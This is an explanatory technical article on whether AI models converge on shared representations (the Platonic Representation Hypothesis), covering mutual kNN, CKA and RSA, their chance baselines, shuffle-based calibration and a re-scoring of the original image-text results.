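# Testing the evidence that AI models converge on shared representations: other metrics, datasets and controls

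## The original measurement and what it reported

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow more capable. It says that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images, text or sound) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Training data are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models recover something of what casts them.

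People who study the insides of models care about convergence because a shared representation would let findings about one model carry over to others. Some writers on AI safety also hope that the shared representation resembles human concepts, which would make it much easier to work out what an AI system knows or aims at. Sceptics answer that models trained on human photographs and human text may converge only on the human record of the world. Both sides need a measurement of how much models converge.

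The evidence that drew the most attention compares image models with language models. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that two models trained on the same data might look alike only because both picked up its quirks. Shared quirks are a less likely explanation when one model learned from pictures and the other from text.

### Representations, kernels and scores

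A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, and each layer turns the input into a list of numbers. That list, a vector, is the input's representation at that layer; researchers also call it an embedding. Comparing the vectors of two networks number by number makes no sense, since the lists can differ in length and the twelfth number in one has no particular relation to the twelfth in the other. The arrangement of many inputs is another matter. Huh and colleagues describe a representation $f$ by its kernel, the table of similarities between every pair of inputs:

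$$K(x_i,x_j)=\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which for vectors of equal length is largest when they point the same way. An alignment score measures how similar two such tables are. (In this literature, "alignment" means only this similarity, not making AI systems do what people intend.) In an example from the paper's project page, if a text model and an image model are aligned, the similarity between the words "apple" and "orange" in the text model should roughly equal the similarity between a picture of an apple and a picture of an orange in the image model.

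Both tables have to cover the same items, so a comparison across modalities needs paired data. Item $i$ is a picture for the image model and that picture's caption for the language model. Researchers compare the models by feeding them a set of inputs called the probe dataset, which is distinct from the models' training data.

Three measures recur throughout the later debate. The original study relied on mutual k-nearest neighbours, or mutual kNN. For each item, find the $k$ items closest to it in model A, then the $k$ closest in model B, and count how many appear on both lists. Divide by $k$, and average over all $n$ items:

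$$\text{mutual kNN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the list for item $i$ in model A. The score runs from 0, when no lists overlap, to 1, when all of them match. The $n$ items searched are the gallery, a term from *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026); the original paper called them a mini-batch. The score does not depend on the order of the neighbours or their distances.

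Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, does use the numerical similarities, and it uses all of them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Let $X$ hold model A's representations, one row per item, with each column shifted to have mean zero, and let $Y$ do the same for model B. The usual linear version is

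$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator equals a sum over every pair of items, with A's similarity for the pair multiplied by B's. Large similarities therefore dominate, and so do the main directions in which the items vary. Rotating a representation or rescaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, and Kornblith and colleagues wanted it that way. They proved that a measure blind to every invertible linear transformation cannot tell apart any two representations in which the items' vectors are linearly independent. That can happen whenever a model has at least as many dimensions as there are items, which is an ordinary situation with a thousand items and a large language model.

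Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. Its practitioners compute the distance between every pair of items in each system and then correlate the two lists of distances:

$$\text{RSA}=\rho\left(\{D^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\,\{D^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right)$$

As the review *Representational geometry* explains, the method is appealing because researchers don't have to work out which neuron in a brain corresponds to which unit in a computer model. Koepke and colleagues set $D$ to cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and $\rho$ to Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks.

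### A score worked by hand

This example uses six items, each with a picture and a caption: a dog, a wolf, a cat, a sofa, a lorry and a car. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, each model places them along a line instead of in a space of a thousand dimensions. The image model has the dog at 0, the wolf at 1, the cat at 3, the sofa at 7, the lorry at 12 and the car at 14. The language model has the wolf at 0, the dog at 4, the cat at 5, the sofa at 7, the car at 12 and the lorry at 13. With $k=2$, the lists of nearest neighbours are as follows.

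| Item | Two nearest, image model | Two nearest, language model | Shared | Share of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, sofa | cat | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | wolf, dog | dog, sofa | dog | 0.5 |
| Sofa | cat, lorry | cat, dog | cat | 0.5 |
| Lorry | car, sofa | car, sofa | car, sofa | 1 |
| Car | lorry, sofa | lorry, sofa | lorry, sofa | 1 |

The last column adds up to 4.5, and dividing by six gives a mutual kNN of 0.75. Two random lists would score 0.4 on average, because each list draws two items from only five. For the original study, with 1,024 items and $k=10$, Koepke and colleagues put the chance level at $k/n$, just under 0.01.

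For the same positions, linear CKA is 0.87 and RSA, computed on plain distances along the line, is about 0.8. Moving the wolf a hundred places further away from everything else in the language model lowers CKA to 0.25 and RSA to 0.36. Mutual kNN stays at exactly 0.75, because the wolf's two nearest neighbours are still the dog and the cat, and the wolf was on no other item's list in that model. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes relational structure, meaning which items go with which, from metric geometry, meaning the numerical relations among them, such as distances. Mutual kNN measures only relational structure.

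### The protocol

The image-text study is simple enough to set out in full, and most later work repeats it with one or two steps altered.

1. **Data.** Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pairs from the Wikipedia-based Image Text dataset (WIT), each a picture from Wikipedia with its caption. These pairs served both as the items under comparison and as the gallery.
2. **Models.** The language models came from three families of increasing size, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The image models were vision transformers of various sizes with five kinds of training. Three of these involve no captions: classifying ImageNet pictures, filling in masked patches (MAE), and the self-supervised method DINOv2. The fourth is CLIP, which learns to match pictures to captions, and the fifth is CLIP after further training on ImageNet classification.
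3. **One vector per item per layer.** A vision transformer carries an extra slot, the class token, that can serve as a summary of the whole picture, and the authors used its vector at each layer. A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and they averaged these.
4. **Clean-up.** Transformers tend to produce a few extreme values, so the authors truncated entries above the 95th percentile. They also scaled each vector to length one.
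5. **Scoring.** They computed mutual kNN with $k=10$ for the possible pairings of an image-model layer with a language-model layer, and reported the highest score. They borrowed the idea from Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares models with brain recordings, because nobody knows in advance at which depth two models should match.
6. **Language skill.** They plotted the score against 1 minus bits per byte. A model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits, and dividing the total by the text's length in bytes puts models with different vocabularies on one scale. The test text was 4 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Subtracting from 1 makes a better model score higher.

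Some of these settings were chosen by trial and error. Using only the language model's last token gave no strong signal. Putting the caption inside a prompt about an image and taking the last token gave a trend similar to that from averaging, but with slightly lower scores. Reporting these attempts is good practice, but they also show that the published protocol was already known to make the trend visible.

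The 1,024 pairs have since become a standard probe dataset. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that the release does not identify its images, so they could not be checked against the paper's own training images. The paper did check the captions, and found at least 43 of the 1,024 among the texts of 940 million web images. Removing those pairs changed the scores of the nine text models it checked by at most 0.002, so the matched captions do not explain those models' scores.

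### The image-text trend

The better a language model was at predicting text, the higher its alignment score with the vision models. Huh and colleagues describe the relationship as linear. They also report that better vision models align more closely with language models. CLIP models scored higher than the others, as expected since they learned from captions, and their scores fell after further training on ImageNet classification. That drop is a useful check on the method, because training a model to sort pictures into fixed categories pulls its representation away from language and should lower the score.

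Scores also rose for the models trained without captions, which matter most to the hypothesis because nothing in their training objective pushed them towards text. The highest score in the study was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the authors left open what a score of that size means. In a smaller test with another dataset, longer captions raised the scores.

The paper then tests whether alignment goes along with ability on other tasks. The authors added newer language models from the OLMo, LLaMA 3, Gemma and Mistral families, measured each model's alignment with DINOv2, and compared it with performance on two benchmarks. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems. Performance on HellaSwag rose linearly with alignment. On GSM8K, the authors describe a pattern that resembles "emergence",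 their word for ability that stays low and then climbs steeply.

The caption to that figure states that alignment predicts performance, which is true in the statistical sense. But larger language models do better on nearly every benchmark, so anything that grows with size or general skill will correlate with HellaSwag scores. Showing that alignment itself carries extra information would require comparing models of equal language skill and different alignment, which the figure does not do. It does show that the trend does not depend on using bits per byte to measure skill.

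### The study of 78 vision models

A separate experiment compared vision models only with each other, so it used no captions. Huh and colleagues computed mutual kNN between pairs of 78 vision models, again with $k=10$, using the same 1,000 validation images from Places-365, a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and beaches.

To rank the models by competence, the researchers used the 19 classification tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). For each task, they trained a linear classifier on each model's frozen representation (linear probing). A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80 per cent of the best result among all 78 models. They then sorted the models into bins by how much of VTAB they could solve and averaged the alignment scores among the models in each bin.

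Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. Models that solved few tasks differed from the strong models and also from each other.

Seventeen of the models in the sample are vision transformers. Sixty are ResNets, an older design, trained with contrastive methods. These methods teach a network to give matching views of an image similar representations. Most of the sixty learned from realistic and synthetic image datasets, some far removed from photographs. The last model is an untrained ResNet. Competence, architecture and training data therefore vary together. If the top bins hold mostly vision transformers trained on large collections of photographs, those models would resemble one another partly because of their shared architecture and data, and the binned averages cannot separate that effect from the effect of competence. The result fits the convergence claim but supports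 it less strongly than the image-text trend does, because the models compared there were trained on different kinds of data.

### Why nearest neighbours, and what CKA showed

The authors first tried CKA, the established measure at the time. According to an appendix, these early efforts "revealed a very weak trend of alignment between models", even within a single modality. The authors then switched to a measure based on nearest neighbours.

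Huh and colleagues explain the change by pointing out that CKA counts every pair of items, including unrelated ones, and they doubt that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates matters much. On this view, a good representation should capture which things are close. This is defensible, and they cite earlier work that also found CKA insensitive to differences that other methods revealed. Still, they made the change after looking at the results. The strong form of the hypothesis is also about a shared representation, and two models that put quite different distances between oranges and Bill Gates do not, strictly, have the same one.

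To connect the measures, the appendix builds an intermediate, which the authors name CKNNA, for centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment. It starts from CKA's sum over pairs of items and multiplies each term by a switch $\alpha(i,j)$:

$$\sum_i\sum_j \alpha(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}$$

Here $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the two models' centred similarities, and $\alpha(i,j)$ is 1 if item $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in both models, and 0 otherwise. A normalising factor, as in CKA, puts the result on a common scale. When $k$ covers the whole gallery, every pair counts and the measure is the same as CKA. Replacing the similarities with 1, so that all near neighbours count equally, turns the sum into mutual kNN multiplied by $nk$. Getting from CKA to mutual kNN therefore takes two steps, dropping the distant pairs and then dropping the similarity values.

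"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports CKNNA for a range of $k$, starting from nearly the whole gallery. The upward trend was inconclusive at large $k$ but became clearer and more consistent across models and tasks as $k$ shrank. Each curve is centred on the smallest model and divided by its standard deviation, so the plot shows how steady the rise is but not how large.

A second appendix compares eight measures. Besides CKA, mutual kNN and CKNNA, they include a version of CKA that corrects for sample bias and SVCCA, which correlates the main directions of two representations. The other three are variants on nearest neighbours. One checks whether neighbour relations lead back to the original item in the other model, and two compare the order of the neighbour lists. Across the 78 vision models, most of these measures correlated highly with one another, with every p-value below $2.24\times10^{-105}$.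 Those p-values are less informative than they look, because 78 models yield about 3,000 pairs and each model appears in 77 of them, so the data points are far from independent. Even measures that rank pairs of vision models in much the same order can differ on whether alignment between images and text rises with scale.

The appendix's claims about images and text are more cautious. The strength of that trend depended on the measure and on the vision model's training task. The original paper therefore already included evidence that its main result was sensitive to the choice of measure.

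### The choices that later work changes

Every step of the protocol involved a choice, and researchers have since re-examined most of these choices. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines two distortions, one from the number of dimensions in a representation and one from picking the best of many layers. You et al. change what the measure compares. Koepke et al. change the neighbourhood size, the gallery, the captions and the list of models, and add sound and video.

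| Choice | Original setting | What later work tries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | Raw scores | Scores rescaled against those from shuffled pairings |
| Measure | Mutual kNN | CKA and RSA after correction; global measures that ignore distances |
| Layer | Best-scoring pair of layers | Corrections for having picked the maximum |
| k | 10 | 1, or a fixed share of the gallery such as n/100 |
| Gallery | 1,024 items | Up to 15 million items |
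| Text | One Wikipedia caption per image | Several captions per image; captions of up to 500 words |
| Probe dataset | WIT | Other collections, such as ImageNet |
| Models | Language models available by early 2024 | Newer and stronger language models |
| Domain | Images and text | Audio, video, molecules and proteins |

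## Theory and simulation: how much alignment arises by chance

Most alignment measures give unrelated representations a score above zero, called the chance baseline. Suppose someone mixed up the captions in a dataset, so that the picture of a dog went with the caption for a lorry. The pairing would carry no information, yet mutual kNN would still be slightly above zero, and CKA could be well above a half.

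Gröger, Wen and Brbić point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, for some measures, the chance baseline rises with a model's width (the number of dimensions in its representation) and depth (its number of layers). Both tend to grow with model size, so a plot of alignment against size could slope upwards without any convergence. A baseline that was the same for every model would do little harm to the comparison.

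### Chance overlap between neighbour lists

For mutual kNN, the baseline follows from counting. Take one item. The other $n-1$ items are candidates for its neighbour list, and model A lists $k$ of them. If model B's representation has no relation to model A's, every candidate has the same probability, $k/(n-1)$, of appearing on B's list. The two lists then share $k\times k/(n-1)$ items on average, and dividing by $k$ gives

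$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mutual kNN}]=\frac{k}{n-1}$$

With $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$, this is 10/1,023, or 0.0098, regardless of width. If shuffling the pairs is what makes the models unrelated, the result holds for any data, since a random shuffle makes every set of $k$ candidates equally likely.

Gröger and colleagues also give the variance of the overlap for a single item. If the 1,024 items were independent, which is only roughly true, chance scores would typically differ from 0.0098 by about 0.001. The highest score in the original study, 0.16, is about sixteen times the chance baseline, so it is not plausibly due to chance.

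The baseline depends on $k$ and $n$, which the researcher chooses. Raising $k$ to 100 lifts it to 0.098. With $k$ kept at 10, it falls below one in a million in a gallery of 15 million items, whereas setting $k$ to $n/100$ holds it near 0.01 at any size. Raw scores from galleries of different sizes therefore have different chance baselines.

RSA has a chance baseline of zero. It correlates two lists of distances, and a correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing them, so under a random pairing the agreements and disagreements cancel. The project page for the calibration work groups RSA with the measures that width inflates, but in the paper's simulations RSA's chance level is near zero at every width.

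### Chance agreement in CKA

CKA adds up squares, and squares cannot cancel. To see what follows, let $X$ and $Y$ hold two sets of unrelated random features for the same $n$ items. Every feature has mean zero and variance one, and no two features are truly correlated. The covariance that a researcher would measure between feature $a$ of $X$ and feature $b$ of $Y$ is

$$C_{ab}=\frac{1}{n-1}\left(\sum_i X_{ia}Y_{ib}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i X_{ia}\sum_j Y_{jb}\right)$$

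The true covariance is zero, and $C_{ab}$ averages zero over many samples, but any one sample contains some accidental covariance. Squaring the bracket and taking the average produces three terms: $n$ from the first sum, $-2$ from the cross term and $+1$ from the last. They add up to $n-1$. Dividing by $(n-1)^2$ leaves an expected square of $1/(n-1)$ for each pair of features. There are $d_x d_y$ such pairs, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the two widths, so

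$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

The cross-covariance energy is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of one model and every feature of the other. With 1,024 items, a typical accidental covariance is about 0.03, which is trivial for one pair of features. But two models of width 768 have 589,824 pairs, and their squared accidental covariances add up to about 577.

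CKA divides this energy by the size of each model's own covariance table. If the features follow a normal distribution, the expected squared size of that table is $d(n+d)/(n-1)$. It comes partly from the variances of the $d$ features and partly from accidental covariances among them. For two models of equal width, the chance level is then roughly

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d(n+d)/(n-1)}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

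For unequal widths it is the geometric mean of the two equal-width values. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the same result for large $n$ and $d$ in this form:

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{n}{d_x}\right)\left(1+\frac{n}{d_y}\right)}}$$

The models in the original image-text study have widths between about 0.19 and 8 times the number of items. The table gives the formula's results across that range and also shows the effect of using ten times as many items.

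| Width of both models | Chance CKA, 1,024 items | Chance CKA, 10,240 items |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) measured CKA between tables of random numbers. They compared one table of 1,024 items by 1,024 features with others that had between 10 and 250,000 features. Uncorrected CKA rose steadily with the number of features in the second table. The formula gives a rise from 0.07 at 10 features to 0.71 at 250,000.

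The inflation does not go away when two models really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove this for normally distributed features that share part of their signal: with the number of items fixed, measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the true similarity. Repeating the calculation above for their set-up gives a simple approximation, in which $c$ is the true CKA:

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{measured}}\approx\frac{n\,c+d}{n+d}$$

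The measured CKA is a weighted average of the true CKA and 1, and the weight on 1 grows with width. Two models with a true CKA of 0.25 would score 0.57 at width 768 and 0.85 at width 4,096, again with 1,024 items. The measured CKA would therefore rise steeply with width even though the true CKA stayed the same.

Canonical correlation analysis looks for matching directions in two representations. In the same team's simulations, its average correlation peaks when the width is close to the number of items and then falls. SVCCA changes little with width because it first reduces each representation to a few main directions.

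### Why real features have lower baselines

The figures in the table are illustrations. Real features correlate with one another, and the items vary mostly along a small number of directions. Chun and colleagues measure a representation's effective dimension with the participation ratio:

$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If fifty directions have equal variance and the rest have none, $\gamma$ is 50. For normally distributed features, the derivation of the chance level still holds with $\gamma$ in place of $d$, and gives $\gamma/(n+\gamma)$.

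A representation with 4,096 dimensions, a variance of 1,000 along one direction and 1 along each of the others has a participation ratio of about 26. With 1,024 items, the chance level for two such models is 0.02, not the 0.80 that their width would suggest. Width alone doesn't determine a real model's baseline, which is a good reason to measure the baseline on the actual representations.

Width still matters in practice. Gröger and colleagues took last-layer features from two families of vision transformers, DINOv2 and AugReg, for 1,024 Wikipedia images. They compared models within each family, where the training data and objective stay the same, and shuffled the pairing to find the level CKA reaches by chance. That level rose with the two models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

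### Debiased CKA

Another way to explain the inflation is that CKA's sum over pairs of items includes each item paired with itself. Every item is similar to itself in both models, so these terms always count as agreement. In a wide random representation, different items are almost perpendicular, so their similarities are near zero. The self-comparisons then account for most of the similarity in both tables, and any two such tables look alike.

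Debiased CKA leaves the self-comparisons out. Let $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ be the two models' similarity tables with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. The method, which uses an estimator by the statistician Le Song and colleagues, first computes

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right]$$

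The first term sums the products over distinct items, and the other two do the centring without reintroducing the diagonal. Debiased CKA is $H(K,L)$ divided by the square root of $H(K,K)\,H(L,L)$. It can range from −1 to 1, and for unrelated representations it scatters around zero.

In Murphy and colleagues' random-number experiment, debiased CKA stayed at zero at every width. They also compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at pictures. With functional MRI, uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher when 720 images were correctly paired than when the pairing was shuffled. With magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, the two scores were the same. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly paired MRI data, mainly in early visual areas. Without the shuffled control, a reader would have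 taken the uncorrected scores as evidence that the networks resemble brains.

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports the same problem in language models. Adding random noise to a representation averaged over tokens raised its uncorrected CKA score but not its debiased CKA score. Noise spreads the variance over more directions, which raises the effective dimension and therefore the chance level of uncorrected CKA.

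Chun and colleagues show that the corrected score, debiased CKA, is right when the true similarity is zero but too low when two systems are similar and the researcher observes only some of their features. By their formula, two identical systems with an effective dimension of 300 would score about 0.40 instead of 1 if the researcher sampled 200 features from each. This matters a great deal for brain recordings, where electrodes pick up a tiny share of the neurons, but much less for AI models, where a researcher can read out every number in a layer.

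### Picking the best of many layers

Reporting only the best-scoring pair of layers, as the original protocol does, inflates the result in a second way. Even if the two layers in every pair are unrelated, the scores vary a little from pair to pair, so the highest of many scores is above the average.

The size of the effect depends on how many pairs there are and how much the scores vary. Let $\mu$ be the average chance score and $M$ the number of layer pairs, which is one model's depth multiplied by the other's. Suppose the probability that any one score exceeds $\mu$ by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ describes the spread. The probability that at least one of the $M$ scores does so is then at most $M e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. This limit only starts to bite once $t$ passes $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$. From there, Gröger and colleagues derive

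$$\mathbb{E}[\text{maximum}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

with a constant $C$ that can be set to 3. The proof does not require the layers to be independent. Neighbouring layers in a real network are in fact very similar, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than $M$.

The factor $\sqrt{2\log M}$ grows slowly with the number of layer pairs $M$. Comparing models with 24 and 32 layers instead of 12 and 24 raises $M$ from 288 to 768, but the factor only from 3.4 to 3.6. For mutual kNN, where chance scores have a spread of about 0.001, picking the best layer pair would raise the chance score from 0.010 to perhaps 0.014. Depth alone could hardly produce the original trend in mutual kNN.

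Searching over layers can inflate CKA scores more, because layers differ in effective dimension. The maximum will then tend to favour layers with the highest baselines, as well as any that score high by chance. An interactive example on the project page uses two unrelated models of width about 256 and only 128 items. Width contributes 0.67 to the CKA score and the search over layers adds 0.16, for a total of 0.83. The 0.16 comes from the formula for the upper bound, so it is closer to a worst case than to a prediction.

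### Calibration by shuffling

Debiasing CKA requires a derivation specific to CKA, and it doesn't correct for the search over layers. Gröger and colleagues propose a general method. For an image model and a language model, they break the pairing between images and texts, rerun the whole analysis, and measure the resulting score.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the true pairing, and record the maximum, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
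2. Put the captions in a random order, so that each picture now goes with an arbitrary caption.
3. Apply this same order to every layer of the language model, recompute all the scores, and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh random orders, $K$ times in all.
5. Pool the $K$ shuffled maxima with $T_{\text{obs}}$ and sort them from lowest to highest. The threshold $\tau$ is the value in position $0.95(K+1)$, rounded up. With 200 shuffles it is the 191st of 201 values.
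6. Rescale the observed maximum to get the calibrated score:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

7. Compute the p-value as 1 plus the number of shuffled maxima that are at least as high as $T_{\text{obs}}$, divided by $K+1$.

Step 3 uses the same order for every layer of the language model to preserve the similarity between them. Shuffling each layer separately would make the layers behave like unrelated models and misstate how much the search inflates the maximum. Step 7 includes the 1 because the true pairing is one of the possible orders, so a p-value can never be zero. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.005.

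This example uses invented CKA scores and only 19 shuffles. A pair of small models has an observed maximum of 0.52. The shuffled maxima are 0.46, 0.45, 0.45, 0.44 and fifteen lower values. The threshold is the 19th smallest of the 20 observed and shuffled maxima, which is 0.46. The calibrated score is (0.52 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46), or 0.11, and the p-value is 1/20. If the observed maximum had been 0.44, the threshold would have been 0.45, the calibrated score 0 and the p-value 5/20.

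A pair of larger models might have an observed maximum of 0.78 and a highest shuffled maximum of 0.75, which gives a calibrated score of 0.03/0.25, or 0.12. Their raw score is well above the first pair's 0.52, but the two pairs are almost equally aligned relative to chance.

Dividing by $1-\tau$ may look like a cosmetic step to keep perfect agreement at 1, but it also does useful work. In the earlier example, the two models with a true CKA of 0.25 scored 0.57 at width 768 and 0.85 at width 4,096, against chance levels of 0.43 and 0.80. Subtracting the chance level and dividing by the remaining room gives 0.25 in both cases. (The actual method uses the 95 per cent threshold instead of the average chance level, so its scores come out slightly lower.)

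### Simulations

Gröger and colleagues tested the method on pairs of artificial representations known to be unrelated. The representations had 128 to 4,096 items and widths of 128 to 2,048, and were drawn from normal distributions and from others with more extreme values. For these sizes, the formula gives chance CKA values from 0.03 to 0.94. With 200 shuffles per comparison, the calibrated scores stayed at zero in every setting for CKA, mutual kNN, RSA and the other measures they tried. The false positive rate was at or below the intended 5 per cent.

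That error rate is unsurprising, because a shuffle test guarantees it whenever the test's assumptions hold, and independent random numbers satisfy them by construction. The method's ability to detect real similarity is more informative, since a test that never detected any would also have no false positives. The team planted a shared signal in both representations and varied its strength. Detection rates rose quickly as the signal got stronger, and signals spread over five or ten directions remained detectable at higher noise levels than a signal along a single direction. When noise overwhelmed the signal, raw scores stayed at around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

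A second simulation varied depth, giving each artificial model between 2 and 128 unrelated layers, with a width eight times the number of items. The maximum raw CKA score rose with the number of layers, while the calibrated maximum stayed flat. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the inflation, because the search still selected the pair that scored highest by chance. The simulation probably overstates the inflation in real networks, because its layers were independent of each other.

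The researchers also compared calibrated CKA with two analytical corrections, using 1,024 items and a range of widths. It closely matched the debiased CKA that Murphy and colleagues recommend. This agreement is good evidence for both methods, because debiased CKA removes self-comparisons algebraically, while calibrated CKA finds the chance level by brute force. Calibrated CKA did not match Chun and colleagues' estimator, which stayed near its maximum at every width when there was a shared signal and fluctuated widely around zero when there wasn't. That estimator corrects for a different problem, unobserved features, so the mismatch doesn't count against either method.

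Thresholds settled after about 50 shuffles, and calibrated scores after 100 to 200. Subtracting the average shuffled score worked about as well as using the 95 per cent threshold. Measuring the result in standard deviations from the shuffled average worked less well, because shuffled CKA scores are skewed when the width is large. Calibration is also fast. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA and 52 for mutual kNN.

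### What the shuffle assumes

The guarantee on false positives assumes exchangeability, which means that if the two models are unrelated, the true pairing should look like a random pairing. Items that come in groups can break this assumption.

Suppose 1,000 items fall into 100 topics of ten. Two models both place items from the same topic close together, but each model's ordering within a topic is random. With $k=3$, each item's three nearest neighbours come from the nine other items in its topic, so the two models' lists overlap by a third on average. Shuffling all the items gives a chance level of 3/999, or 0.003. The observed score of 0.33 is more than a hundred times higher, although all the agreement comes from the topics.

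Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data. In this example, shuffling captions only within each topic would give a chance level of 0.33 and correctly show that the models share nothing finer than the topics. Moving whole topics around together tests whether the models agree on how the topics relate to one another. This second kind of shuffle suits video frames, because ten frames from one clip are nearly the same picture and shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. The right shuffle depends on what the researcher wants to count as agreement. If sharing topics counts, the full shuffle is a fair test, but it can't show whether the models share anything finer.

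Scoring above chance is also easy. When the team applied the method to the 204 pairs of models from the original study, every pair passed at the 5 per cent level on both CKA and mutual kNN. With 1,024 items, a mutual kNN score of 0.013 could be statistically significant for a single layer pair, even though it would mean that the models agree on only about one neighbour in 77. If photographs and diagrams had different kinds of captions, two models that had picked up only that difference would probably pass too. The convergence claim is about a trend, so the relevant test is whether calibrated scores still rise with capability across the original models.

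Testing 204 pairs of unrelated models at the 5 per cent level would produce about ten false positives, so the team applies a standard correction (Benjamini-Hochberg) that limits the expected share of false discoveries. The project page also lists problems that shuffling cannot fix: an unsuitable probe dataset, a mismatch between the probe data and the models' training data, and a biased choice of models to compare.

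## Re-scoring the original models after correcting for size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić re-ran the original image-text study in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using calibrated scores that set chance at zero for every pair of models. They used the same 1,024 items and the same models, and again reported the best-scoring pair of layers. The 12 language models and 17 vision models make 204 pairs. Model widths range from 0.19 to 8 times the number of items.

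### Correlations before and after calibration

A CKA score of 0.3 and a mutual kNN score of 0.3 don't mean the same thing, so the team compared trends instead of scores. They ranked the language models by how well they predict text and, for each measure, computed the Pearson correlation between rank and alignment score. The last column of this table adds a 95 per cent confidence interval for the calibrated correlation, based on 12 language models.

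| Measure | Pairs | Before | After | Interval for "after" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 | −0.17 to 0.81 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 | −0.28 to 0.77 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 | −0.58 to 0.57 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 | −0.24 to 0.79 |
| RV coefficient | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 | −0.32 to 0.75 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.51 to 0.95 |
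| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.40 to 0.94 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 204 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 to 0.96 |

The RBF kernel replaces the inner product with a similarity that decreases with distance. Procrustes rotates one set of points to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Calibrating Procrustes takes a lot of computing, so the team ran it only on the 48 pairs that include a DINOv2 model. They also ran the RV coefficient only on those pairs. The RV coefficient equals linear CKA when the features have mean zero, so its row shows linear CKA for DINOv2 alone. The calibrated correlation in that row is 0.31, compared with 0.45 for all the vision models.

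The measures that compare whole representations lost roughly half or more of their correlation with capability, while the nearest-neighbour measures lost almost none. Plotting the scores against bits per byte instead of rank gave the same pattern.

The 0.86 correlation for uncorrected CKA is compatible with the weak trend that led Huh and colleagues to give up on CKA. A correlation measures how steadily a score rises, regardless of how far. A score that rises from 0.50 to 0.53 in even steps has a correlation near 1.

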